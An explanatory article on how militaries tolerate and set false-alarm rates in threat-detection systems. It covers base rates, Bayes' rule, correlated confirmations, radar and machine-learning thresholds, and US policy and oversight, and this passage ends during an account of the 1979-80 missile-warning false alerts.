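# Tolerance of known false positives in military threat-detection systems

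## What a false positive is and why rare threats make most alarms false

A threat-detection system examines many objects, people or events and reports the few that look like threats. Examples include missile-warning satellites, air-defence radars, programs that watch computer networks for break-ins, and analysts who compile lists of suspected militants. A false positive, or false alarm, is a report of a threat where there is none. All such systems produce some. In 1979 and 1980, American missile-warning centres received false reports of Soviet attacks, and in 2003 Patriot missile batteries shot down allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq.

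Armed forces keep using threat-detection systems even though they usually know the systems make errors. A known false positive is a false alarm whose rate, cause or kind the organisation knew about beforehand, even if it could not know which particular alarm was false. The number an organisation tolerates depends partly on choice and partly on how rare real threats are. When threats are rare, most alarms are false even in a very good system, and people who have not calculated the proportion tend to guess it badly wrong.

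### Four outcomes and two rates

A threat is either there or not, and the detector either raises an alarm or doesn't. That gives four outcomes: a correct alarm, a false alarm, a miss (a real threat that the detector does not report, also called a false negative) and a correct silence.

An early set of such counts comes, conveniently, from an army. In the spring of 1884 Sergeant John Park Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued forecasts of whether tornadoes would occur in the United States east of the Rocky Mountains. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, give his totals for three months:

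| | Tornado came | No tornado came |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 correct alarms | 72 false alarms |
| Finley forecast none | 23 misses | 2,680 correct silences |

The detection rate is the share of real threats that a system flags. Finley's forecasts flagged 28 of 51 tornadoes, or 55%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the system flags, which for Finley was 72 of 2,752, or 2.6%. But 72 of his 100 tornado warnings were false.

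The same 72 false alarms were 2.6% of the occasions when no tornado came and 72% of the occasions when Finley predicted one. Tornadoes came on fewer than 2% of all occasions. This is the base rate, or how common real threats are among everything the system examines. Because it was so low, false alarms on a small fraction of the harmless occasions were enough to outnumber the correct predictions of a tornado.

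Finley had instead advertised his overall accuracy, which was more than 96%. Within months, a critic named Gilbert answered that someone who never forecast a tornado would have done better, with a score of 98.2%. Yet Finley was good at forecasting tornadoes. Ebert and Milne calculate that he got about 15 times as many right as random guessing would have. Overall accuracy is therefore close to worthless as a measure for rare events.

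Specialists also confuse the two false-alarm figures. In *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), meteorologists corrected an earlier article of their own that had used the wrong one of these two terms for a statistic. They also checked 26 articles in American Meteorological Society journals that used the terms and found that 10 departed from the accepted definitions. "A false alarm rate of 1%" could therefore describe two very different sensors, one that flags 1% of harmless aircraft and one whose alarms are false 1% of the time.

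A second problem is that calculating the false-positive rate requires a count of correct silences, the times a system rightly gave no alarm, and for many military systems nobody can say what that count is. A satellite that watches a missile field all day and rightly reports nothing could be counted as correct once, once per scan or once per silo. Ebert and Milne discuss measures that leave out correct silences, and consider them useful only where their number is unknown or ill-defined. Such cases are unusual in weather forecasting but common in military warning, where the meaningful figures are often just the number of false alarms per day and the share of alarms that are false.

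### Bayes' rule and a radar

An operator looking at an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be real. Bayes' rule, named after the mathematician Thomas Bayes, gives the answer: take the alarms that real threats cause, and divide them by all alarms. With *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-positive rate,

$$P(\text{threat} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}$$

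A hypothetical radar examines 10,000 tracks a day, each the record of one moving object. It flags 0.1% of harmless tracks and 95% of hostile ones, and one hostile track appears every 100 days. Over those 100 days, the radar examines a million tracks and raises about 1,000 false alarms, or ten a day, and an average of 0.95 correct ones. Although it classifies 99.9% of tracks correctly, only about one in 1,050 of its alarms is real.

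Improving the detection rate hardly changes that. If the radar caught every hostile track, about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. Halving the false-positive rate instead would bring the figure to about one in 530. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson made this argument about programs that watch for computer break-ins. He assumed a small installation with 100,000 events a day, two of them break-ins. A program that caught both and flagged one harmless event in 1,000 would produce about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms would be real. To make two-thirds of the alarms real, the program would have to flag no more than one harmless event in 100,000. At that rate, even if the program caught only 70% of break-ins, 58% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson concluded that the false-positive rate is the limiting factor for such systems.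 More than twenty years later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found the false-alarm rates of machine-learning detectors "only nominally better" than those of the data-mining tools of Axelsson's day.

In 2006 the psychologist Floyd Rudmin applied Bayes' rule to mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA), and Schneier on Security's *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy* republished the calculation with approval. Rudmin supposed 1,000 terrorists among 300 million people, a system that identifies 40% of them, and a false-positive rate of 0.01%. Such a system would flag 400 terrorists and 30,000 innocent people, so 1.3% of the people flagged would be terrorists. Rudmin called the system useless, but that conclusion is stronger than the calculation supports.

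Readers who objected in the comments were right that the list is still informative. Before the screening, one person in 300,000 was a terrorist; on the list, one in 76 is. The radar's alarms are informative in the same way, since each one raises the probability of a hostile track from one in a million to one in 1,050. If a place on the list leads to an hour of an analyst's time, that could be well worth it, but an arrest or a missile strike would be much harder to justify. One commenter noted that the probability can't determine what to do until someone decides how bad each kind of error is, and any formula for choosing a threshold has to start there too.

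The result also depends heavily on the base rate, which for attacks is a guess. Axelsson admitted that real figures for break-ins were hard to find, and there are none for a nuclear first strike. Suppose that in a crisis one hostile track appears every day instead of every 100 days. With the same radar and settings, about one alarm in 12 is now real. An officer who believes war is close is right to take alarms more seriously, but only if that belief is correct. If it isn't, the officer gives a false alarm roughly ninety times the credence it deserves.

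### A second check, and what happens when it is not independent

The standard remedy is to check each alarm with a second sensor. Suppose every radar alarm goes to an infrared camera that passes 1% of the false alarms and 95% of the real ones, and that the camera's errors are independent of the radar's. Over 100 days, the camera cuts the false alarms from 1,000 to ten and passes 0.90 real alarms on average, so about 8% of the remaining alarms are real. The crew now sees a false alarm every ten days instead of ten a day, but the two sensors together miss 9.75% of hostile tracks, compared with 5% for the radar alone.

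The improvement is this large because each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a threat. The radar alarm multiplies them by 950, which is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, and the camera's agreement multiplies them by another 95. Odds of one to a million become about one to eleven. But multiplying is valid only if the camera's chance of confirming a false alarm does not depend on why the radar raised it. Independent confirmation means a second check by a sensor or source that does not share the first one's causes of error.

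Layers of warm and cool air can bend radar beams and create false echoes, and a second radar on the same hill will often show the same echoes. Two computers fed the same corrupted data will agree, as will two analysts who have read the same mistaken report. Suppose that some share of the radar's false alarms comes from a cause that makes the second check wrong every time, and that the rest behave as before.

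| Share of false alarms with a common cause | False alarms left in 100 days | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 in 12 |
| 1% | 20 | 1 in 23 |
| 10% | 109 | 1 in 120 |
| 50% | 505 | 1 in 560 |
| All | 1,000 | 1 in 1,110 |

A common cause behind just one false alarm in a hundred roughly halves the value of the second check. With one in ten, nearly all the false alarms that survive are of the common kind, and a better camera would scarcely help: if it rejected every other false alarm, 100 would still get through. The bottom row is slightly worse than the radar on its own, because the camera then removes no false alarms and still throws away 5% of the real ones. (Overlap in the misses does no such harm. If the camera tends to overlook the same hostile tracks as the radar, the pair misses fewer than 9.75%.)

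A commander who hears that "two systems confirm it" needs to know what the systems have in common, which the display rarely shows.

### Moving the threshold and improving the detector

Most detectors begin with a score, such as the strength of an echo or the number of suspicious features, and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. Harmless and hostile tracks overlap in their scores, so no threshold separates them cleanly. Lowering the threshold catches more threats but also flags more harmless tracks. Plotting the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold shows this trade-off as a curve, called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

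If the scores of harmless and hostile tracks both follow bell curves of equal width, which is a textbook simplification, the invented radar has options like these:

| Threshold | Hostile tracks caught | False alarms per day | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 99% | 80 | 1 in 8,100 |
| Original | 95% | 10 | 1 in 1,050 |
| Higher | 85% | 1 | 1 in 120 |

Lowering the threshold to catch four more hostile tracks in a hundred produces eight times as many false alarms. Raising the threshold alone can cut false alarms to one every ten days, the rate achieved with the independent camera, but the radar then misses about 32% of hostile tracks, compared with under 10% when the camera is used. All three settings in the table lie on one curve that trades missed tracks against false alarms, and adding the camera moves the crew to a better curve, with fewer misses at the same false-alarm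 rate.

*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (US National Research Council, 2003), a review of lie-detector tests of the sort that security agencies give their staff, plots results from 52 laboratory datasets alongside two trade-off curves with accuracy indexes of 0.81 and 0.91. The index is the chance that a randomly chosen liar scores as more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Assuming bell curves again, a test that wrongly flags 10% of truthful people catches 48% of liars if it is on the lower curve and 73% if it is on the upper one. An examiner can lower the threshold on the worse test so that it also catches 73% of liars, but it then wrongly flags about 27% of truthful people.

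An agency that reports a higher detection rate after a failure may have built a better detector, or it may have only lowered the threshold for raising an alarm, which wrongly flags more people. Distinguishing the two requires comparing the false-positive rates before and after the change.

### Screening a whole population

A system that screens people can also produce false alarms by comparing each person with a very long list of suspicious features. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, Pollanen (2025) imagines a system that records 1,000 yes-or-no attributes per person, such as places visited and payments made. Each attribute has a 0.5% chance of matching an innocent person, and the system flags anyone with at least 15 matches.

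Fifteen coincidences are weaker evidence than they sound, because the system accepts *any* 15 of the 1,000 attributes. An innocent person has about a 3 in 10<sup>35</sup> chance of matching 15 attributes chosen in advance, but a 0.0226% chance of matching at least 15 of the 1,000. The second figure comes from a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of rare events, with an average of five matches per innocent person. In a city of a million innocent people, that makes about 226 false alarms. If ten real plotters also lived there and the system caught them all, about 4% of the people flagged would be plotters.

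More data can suddenly make this worse. If the list doubles to 2,000 attributes and the threshold stays at 15, Pollanen's formula gives about 83,000 false alarms in the same city. He concludes that beyond a certain scale no adjustment of the threshold can prevent failure. That seems too strong, at least for this example, since raising the threshold to 24 would bring the count back to about 120. But the system would then miss every plotter who matches fewer than 24 attributes. Pollanen gives a simple formula for that loss but does not estimate it, since it depends on how real targets behave.

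Chance matches are also unevenly distributed. Pollanen compares two neighbourhoods of 100,000 innocent people each, under a system that checks 100 attributes and flags anyone who matches at least three. In the first neighbourhood, each attribute matches by chance 0.5% of the time, which produces about 1,400 false alarms. In the second, where surveillance is heavier, the rate is 2%, which produces about 32,300. Quadrupling the chance of a match on each attribute therefore produces 23 times as many false alarms, a difference hidden by a single false-positive rate for the whole city.

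Common causes also matter within a single score. A person who lives beside one suspicious address passes all the neighbouring ones too, so a dozen matches may reflect a single fact. In Pollanen's example of a city divided into 10,000 location cells, such overlap leaves the equivalent of about 64 independent observations. He calls this part of the work heuristic, and the figure deserves little weight because his definition of the effective number, read literally, makes it rise with correlation when it should fall. He is still right that correlation leaves fewer independent observations. In a mock screening system he built from census records of 30,162 people, using 15 mildly correlated attributes, false alarms at middling thresholds ran 1.1 to 1.6 times above the prediction for independent attributes. He had no data from a working surveillance system, so his argument is mathematical, with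 illustrations, and does not show how often any real agency errs.

### What it can mean to tolerate a known error

Tolerating false positives, in the plainest sense, means deliberately choosing an error rate that others can dispute and that someone is responsible for. CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, says forecasters may be justified in warning too often of fog at airports because a missed fog is so costly. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious computer commands that produced far more false positives than its developers expected. They attributed the excess to the base rate. They chose not to reduce the number further because that would risk more misses, and preferred to have human analysts sift the alarms.

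An organisation can also know of a particular fault and leave it unrepaired. For example, the radar's technicians might discover a software error that labels a certain airliner hostile whenever it makes a steep turn near the coast, with the repair not due until next year. This might add one false alarm a month to the usual 300. The total would stay well within the accepted rate, which is how such a fault survives. But accepting this fault is different from accepting a 0.1% rate of background errors, because the fault affects the same aircraft every time, any second check that relies on the same software will repeat it, and the technicians could warn the crew today.

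Finally, an organisation may know that a kind of error exists without having measured how often it happens, as with the polygraph. The National Research Council noted that truthful people who are very anxious about the test may be especially likely to fail it, and that accuracy can differ between a criminal investigation and the routine screening of employees. The studies behind the Council's trade-off curves mostly used mock crimes, in which the consequences of being judged a liar almost never resembled the real ones. Polygraph examiners claimed that such studies understate the test's accuracy on motivated subjects, but the Council found neither a compelling theory nor clear evidence for that. An agency that relies on the test in the field accepts a false-positive rate that it did not choose and cannot state, and it would not notice if the rate doubled.

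## How armed forces set the rate of false alarms they will accept

Whether to respond to an alarm depends on how likely it is to be real and how much harm each kind of error would do. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar in the mid-twentieth century, accounts for that harm by assigning a value to each error.

Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *C*<sub>fa</sub> the cost of responding to a false alarm and *C*<sub>miss</sub> the cost of failing to respond to a real threat. Responding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*<sub>fa</sub>, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* *C*<sub>miss</sub>. Responding is the cheaper course when

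$$p > \frac{C_{fa}}{C_{fa} + C_{miss}}$$

If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the cut-off for responding is a 1% probability that the threat is real. At that cut-off, 99 in 100 responses would be to false alarms, but the policy would still be correct given the relative harms.

The evidence needed to reach a 1% probability of attack depends on the base rate. If one event in a million is a threat, the odds start at 1 to 999,999 and have to rise to 1 to 99, so the evidence must be about 10,100 times more likely to appear during an attack than without one. An alarm from the hypothetical radar in the previous section multiplies the odds by only 950, so a commander with a 1% threshold should not respond to it alone. If the independent infrared camera agrees, the combined multiplier is about 90,000, well above the 10,100 required.

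### Which inputs are judgments

Engineers can measure the false-positive rate fairly well because harmless events are common in peacetime. The detection rate is harder to measure, and for a nuclear attack they have to estimate it from test launches and simulations. The base rate of attacks is an intelligence estimate. How serious a false alarm or a missed attack would be is a political and military judgment that properly belongs to commanders and ministers.

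A tenfold change in the judged base rate or cost ratio changes the strength of evidence required about tenfold. Suppose two officers each change both inputs in the example above by a factor of ten, one in the direction that makes a response easier to justify and the other in the direction that makes it harder. The first would respond to evidence 100 times more likely during an attack than otherwise, while the second would require evidence a million times more likely.

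People who never discuss how much worse a miss is than a false alarm still settle on a ratio in practice. A crew that responds to every alarm from the hypothetical radar acts as if a miss were at least 1,050 times as bad as a false alarm, even if we treat all the alarms as equally strong. An engineer may have chosen the ratio for the crew by leaving a factory setting unchanged.

The harm from each type of error is also easy to misstate. The harm from a miss is only the damage that a response would have prevented, so if the interceptors work half the time, it is about half the damage from the attack. The harm from a false alarm should include the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond more slowly or weakly after many alarms have proved false. The formula applies to one alarm at a time, so it omits this effect unless someone adds it.

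The harm from a false alarm also depends on the response. Waking a duty officer does almost no harm, while firing a missile at an airliner may kill hundreds of people, so one sensor can need several alarm thresholds. If the response is an attack on a person, the law of war also requires forces to presume that the person is a civilian in cases of doubt, regardless of the expected harm.

### Constant-false-alarm-rate radar

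A radar divides the space around it into cells by distance and direction, and measures the power that comes back from each one. The power is never zero, because the receiver produces noise of its own and rain, waves and hills return echoes. A fixed threshold that works on a clear day would bring a flood of false alarms in a storm. Constant-false-alarm-rate radar instead moves the threshold with the background. For each cell, the processor does three things:

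1. It averages the power in the neighbouring cells to estimate the noise, skipping the nearest ones because a strong echo can spill into them.
2. It multiplies that average by a fixed number.
3. It reports a detection if the power in the cell exceeds the result.

The designer chooses the multiplier, α, to give the wanted false-alarm rate. Receiver noise power follows an exponential distribution, so the chance that it exceeds α times its average is e<sup>−α</sup>. For a rate of one in a million per cell, α is the natural logarithm of a million, or 13.8. This assumes an exact value for the average. If the processor estimates the average from only 16 neighbouring cells, the estimate will sometimes be too low, and α has to rise to about 21.9 to keep the same rate.

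A radar that scans a million cells every ten seconds, with a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm in each cell, will average one false alarm per scan, or 8,640 a day. Raising the threshold multiplier from 13.8 to 16.1 would cut the number to 864 a day, but the radar would miss some weak targets. A program called the tracker filters out most of the false alarms by looking for detections that line up from scan to scan as a moving object's would.

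Suppose that after each detection the tracker checks the 100 cells that an object could have reached by the next scan. Noise will produce a second detection in one of them about once in 10,000 tries, which reduces 8,640 false alarms a day to fewer than one. If the tracker also requires a third detection, noise will produce a false track about once in 32 years. However, the crew waits 20 seconds longer for each track, and the tracker misses some real targets, because a target that the radar detects on 90% of scans is detected on three scans in a row only 73% of the time. Designers can relax the rule to three detections in five scans, which such a target satisfies 99% of the time.

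These calculations cover only false alarms caused by noise. A flock of birds or an airliner returns a real echo, scan after scan, so it passes both the threshold and the tracker. Crews rely on further filters, such as limits on speed and size, to remove harmless objects, and commands have changed those filters after a missed threat. The rate at which a radar calls harmless aircraft hostile can therefore still vary, even if the radar has a "constant false alarm rate".

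The rate of false alarms from noise can vary. On a coastline, a radar cell over land may have mostly calm water around it, so the estimated background is too low and false alarms rise. Two aircraft flying close together have the opposite effect, because each raises the detection threshold for the other.

A steady false-alarm rate can also hide a loss of detection. In a standard textbook model of a fluctuating target whose echo averages 100 times the noise, a radar with a threshold of 13.8 times the average noise detects the target on 87% of scans. If jamming raises the noise tenfold, the threshold also rises tenfold, and detection falls to 28%. The false-alarm rate does not change, so a crew that judged the radar's performance by its false alarms would not notice the loss.

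### Choosing a cut-off for a machine-learning detector

Machine-learning detectors have no simple noise formula, so developers choose the cut-off by experiment. For example, to build a program that separates drones from birds in camera images, they train it on one set of labelled images and hold back another, the validation data. The program gives each validation image a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the developers count how many drones and birds score above each possible cut-off. The cut-off they select, with its rates of missed drones and false alarms, is the operating point.

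A customer might accept a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, which allows ten false alarms if the validation data contain 10,000 birds. The developers then set the cut-off just below the tenth-highest bird score. If 900 of the 1,000 drones in the same data score above it, the detection rate is 90%. The developers should then repeat the count on a separate set of images, because they chose the cut-off to suit the validation data.

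Ten errors on 10,000 birds are too few to estimate the false-positive rate precisely, and the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%. Even a program that made no errors on 10,000 birds might have a true rate as high as three in 10,000. Supporting a claim of one in a million would require about three million harmless images without an error. Those images must also be independent, because a thousand video frames of the same gull provide little more evidence than one.

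Operators also readily misread the confidence score, taking 0.9 to mean a 90% chance of a drone. Suppose the developers have checked that it does mean this on the validation data, where one image in 11 shows a drone. At a base where one image in 10,000 shows a drone, the same score means a chance of less than 1%, although the false-positive rate hasn't changed.

In other cases the false-positive rate itself changes between testing and use. The new site may have different birds, winter light or a replacement camera. An enemy may fly drones like birds or release harmless objects that resemble drones, and test images cannot include tricks invented after they were collected. A software update can shift every score while the cut-off stays the same.

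To measure a system's false alarm rate in operation, an armed force has to find out what each flagged object was. Wreckage may reveal a mistaken shoot-down, but an alarm the crew dismissed usually leaves nothing to examine. Unless the force checks alarms afterwards, it knows only the rate measured in testing.

### What official rules require

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) is the main American rule on weapons that can select targets automatically. It requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, and the tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as anticipated and that failures are unlikely and their consequences small. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must stop or request further input from the operator.

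The directive's sections on policy and responsibilities set no maximum false-alarm rate for weapons in general, though an individual weapon's key performance parameters, the requirements it must meet, could include one. The closest provision requires the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to include "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons among research priorities. The same official oversees test standards, with particular attention to unintended engagements.

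Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. The directive waives this senior review for human-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases and crewed vessels or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as the weapons engage objects and not people. These weapons, which leave their crews the least time to question an alarm, still go through ordinary approvals and testing.

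As written, the directive leaves out many threat detectors. It excludes unarmed platforms, cyberspace capabilities and any system that is not a weapon. It therefore does not cover a missile-warning satellite or a program that ranks intelligence reports for an analyst, even if the analyst's conclusion leads to an attack.

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. It also gave the military and intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI. The methods may stay partly secret, because the memorandum allows different classification levels and calls for publication only "where appropriate". The memorandum defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions", but does not specify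 how many failures would be too many.

The existing directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported, but it makes the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer responsible for writing such guidance. The deadline for updating the directive fell in early September. No replacement appears to be public, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates the latest version to January 2023.

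Similarly, NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021 that call for reliable applications, tested throughout their lives within well-defined uses. The principles do not specify an acceptable error rate.

For counter-drone systems, the most recent American guidance concerns speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum in September 2026 to shorten approvals, and ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises its terms. Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Where tests point to "low or manageable risk", officials are to grant interim approval while the longer paperwork continues. The summary gives no number for either adjective. (Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.)

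It makes sense to consider the risk of delay, because a base without a working detector misses every drone. But the procedure gives officials who are unsure a reason to approve. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a joint counter-drone task force, while ExecutiveGov mentions no similar requirement for one who approves a system that later proves prone to false alarms. The memorandum does not change the rules on operational use, so it affects which systems reach the crews and how soon.

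No numerical limit on false alarms appears to be public for American missile-warning or counter-drone systems, though classified specifications or contracts may contain one. Without a public limit, outsiders can't tell whether a force chose its false-alarm rate, or whether a particular alarm was within the rate it had agreed to accept.

### Staffing and oversight in the 2026 GAO report

General requirements of this kind depend on people who can interpret them and check the results. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the Pentagon's arrangements in *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026. The report covers "responsible AI", the department's programme for making AI systems safe and trustworthy, so its findings apply to false alarms only indirectly.

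Officials told GAO that the department had 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the division promoting responsible AI across all of them had filled three of its ten authorised posts, and that officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. A council where different parts of the department could raise problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and four components told GAO that they had difficulties during that period that more collaboration could have eased. The council has met since, but it had no charter setting out its duties or how often it meets.

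GAO also surveyed officials about ten projects, including automatic target recognition. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials for six of the ten projects said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Officials for four said their project's requirements did not match the department's responsible-AI principles. Officials for three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

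The answers about monitoring matter most here, because test figures go out of date and a force would find this out through monitoring. They are weak evidence, though, because answering "don't know" doesn't mean "no", some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten selected projects can't represent 378. Most of the teams had taken at least first steps towards the principles. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that the principles come from a memorandum and do not have the force of a department instruction.

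The Pentagon agreed with both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing, but had carried out neither by October 22. Hegseth said in a January speech that the danger of moving too slowly with military AI outweighs "the impacts of imperfect alignment". He was speaking about adoption in general, but he weighed two harms against each other as the cost rule does, without estimating the size of either.

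The office that evaluates weapons in realistic operational tests has shrunk as well. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* describes a GAO review, which found that in May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. Its staffing later recovered in part. Under the autonomy directive, this office judges whether tests have given enough confidence in a weapon and sets standards for collecting data once the weapon is in the field. Its cuts may therefore affect false-alarm rates more than the vacancies in the responsible-AI division do.

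### One strict threshold or several stages

The main design choice is whether to rely on one strict threshold or to use a loose first stage that flags many objects, followed by stricter checks that remove most of them. The table compares the two approaches for the hypothetical radar and its optional camera, again assuming one hostile track every 100 days. It counts the burden of responding to every remaining alarm, with one false response as the unit.

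| Design | False responses in 100 days | Hostile tracks missed | Total cost if a miss costs 99 | Total cost if a miss costs 9,999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never respond | 0 | 100% | 99 | 9,999 |
| Original threshold | 1,000 | 5% | 1,005 | 1,500 |
| Higher threshold | 100 | 15% | 115 | 1,600 |
| Very high threshold | 8 | 34% | 41 | 3,380 |
| Original threshold, then camera | 10 | 10% | 20 | 985 |
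| Lower threshold, then camera | 80 | 6% | 86 | 675 |

When a miss carries a loss of 99, responding to every alarm at the original threshold produces ten times the total loss of never responding. At this ratio, the very high threshold gives the lowest loss for the radar alone, but it lets a third of hostile tracks through. Adding the camera to the original threshold halves that loss. When a miss carries a loss of 9,999, the design with the loosest first stage has the lowest total loss.

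These totals leave out the cost of pointing the camera. The cost rule applies to that step too, and it justifies a low-cost response on much weaker evidence. If checking an alarm costs a thousandth as much as a false response and could avert a miss that costs 99 times as much as one, it is worthwhile when the chance that the alarm is real is as low as about one in 100,000. At the lower threshold, one alarm in 8,100 is real, so every alarm is worth checking.

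The advantage of a loose first stage disappears quickly if the second check makes the same errors. Suppose that one in ten false alarms has a cause that always fools the camera too. With a miss weighted at 9,999, the loss from the lower threshold with the camera rises from 675 to about 1,470, barely better than the original threshold without a camera. The loss from the original threshold with the camera rises only to about 1,080, making it the better choice. A force that loosens its first stage before testing whether the second stage's errors are independent could easily end up worse off.

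The second stage is often a person, who may err in two opposite ways. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt. Operators who see the machine's score before looking at the picture are especially prone to this, which makes them a poor source of independent confirmation. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that service members need to recognise when they should not delegate a decision to a machine.

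The cry-wolf effect works in the opposite direction, making operators more likely to dismiss alarms. At the lower threshold, an operator would see 80 alarms a day, but only about one real threat every hundred days. Dismissing every alarm would be right nearly every time, and the operator would learn this from experience. Supervisors can insert artificial threats among the alarms and record how many the operator wrongly dismisses. Otherwise, nobody knows the error rate of the second stage, even if engineers have carefully measured that of the first.

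Splitting detection into stages also divides responsibility unevenly. The autonomy directive applies to the weapon at the end of the chain, but a separate sensor or ranking program at the start may fall outside it. The counter-drone memorandum likewise exempts passive sensors from extensive legal review because they are not weapons. That is reasonable for a sensor that only prompts someone to look, but it becomes risky when the later check is hurried or relies on the same data. The people who let the first stage raise more false alarms may expect the operator to catch them, while the operator may assume that any alarm has a good reason behind it.

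The number of stages a force can use depends on how long the threat takes to arrive. A missile close to a ship leaves the crew seconds, so they may have to rely on a single automatic threshold, with a person able to stop the response. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive. The United States used part of that time for a series of conferences, which brought in higher-ranking officers as an alarm began to look more serious.

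## United States missile warning, 1979 and 1980

The officers in those conferences had a few minutes to decide whether the numbers on a screen reflected a real attack. In November 1979 the numbers came from a test program, and in May and June 1980 from a faulty computer chip. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the June alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee and published counts of how often warnings had led to such conferences. Researchers can now check much of their account against declassified memoranda.

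### From the satellite to the command post

Infrared satellites would detect a Soviet attack first, from the heat of burning rocket motors. Coastal radars called Pave Paws should detect any missiles launched from submarines within minutes. The radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) should detect intercontinental missiles several minutes later, and another radar, PARCS, would track those missiles near the end of their flight. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, called this double detection "a fundamental and critical design feature". Because satellites sense heat and radars track solid objects, a natural event that causes a false alarm in one will seldom cause one in the other.

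The information went to four command posts. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command in Colorado, judged whether an attack was under way. The Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska controlled the bombers. The other two were the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and its alternate at Fort Ritchie, Maryland.

Satellites and Pave Paws sent their data directly to all four posts. Every other sensor reported only to NORAD, whose computers passed the results on. A duty officer at SAC therefore had two displays of any submarine attack, one direct and one from NORAD, but depended on NORAD for BMEWS radar data. Anyone who compared the two displays before acting could catch a mistake by NORAD's computers.

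### Three conferences and their counts

Duty officers held a missile display conference to discuss an unclear detection. If the NORAD commander thought a threat was possible, the next step was a threat assessment conference, which brought in more senior officers and began measures to help forces survive an attack. The last step, a missile attack conference, brought in the president. SAC also had its own procedure and could send bomber crews to their aircraft without waiting for a conference.

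Hart and Goldwater gave these totals:

| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 | 3,703 |
| Missile display, to evaluate a possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 | 147 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |

That is nearly seven routine conferences a day, and a possible threat about every four days. The senators explained that the satellites had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch without overwhelming the crews with irrelevant detections, and called this balance "a continuing problem".

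The 3,854 conferences in the table include routine ones that crews held when they moved or reconfigured a sensor in a way that might produce odd data, so not all of them were false positives. The monthly rate of routine conferences almost tripled in 1980, but the senators did not say whether the cause was more launches, more reconfiguration or a more sensitive setting.

Officials also used "false alarm" much more narrowly. In March 1978 the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, told President Jimmy Carter that there had been seven false alarms since 1960, and that NORAD had expressed no confidence in any of them (Brzezinski 1978, *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*). Three months later his military assistant, Colonel William Odom, reported that a computer mistake in the PARCS system had caused the third threat assessment conference of that year (Odom 1978, *Daily Report Item*). Odom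 thought an attack very unlikely from the beginning, because PARCS came so late in the warning sequence that other sensors should already have detected a real one.

### Two alarms that began with sensors

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon put Odom on a conference call. A radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon, one of three on the West Coast, indicated that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles offshore. Odom (1979) told Brzezinski in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that the duty officer should technically have escalated the call to include Brzezinski and the defense secretary. The officer considered doing so but held back because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

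Odom found it "very chilling" to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. But one can be confident that a radar is working without being confident that an attack is under way. A few weeks earlier, PARCS had accurately tracked an object and reported the track with high confidence, but the object was a piece of space debris falling out of orbit.

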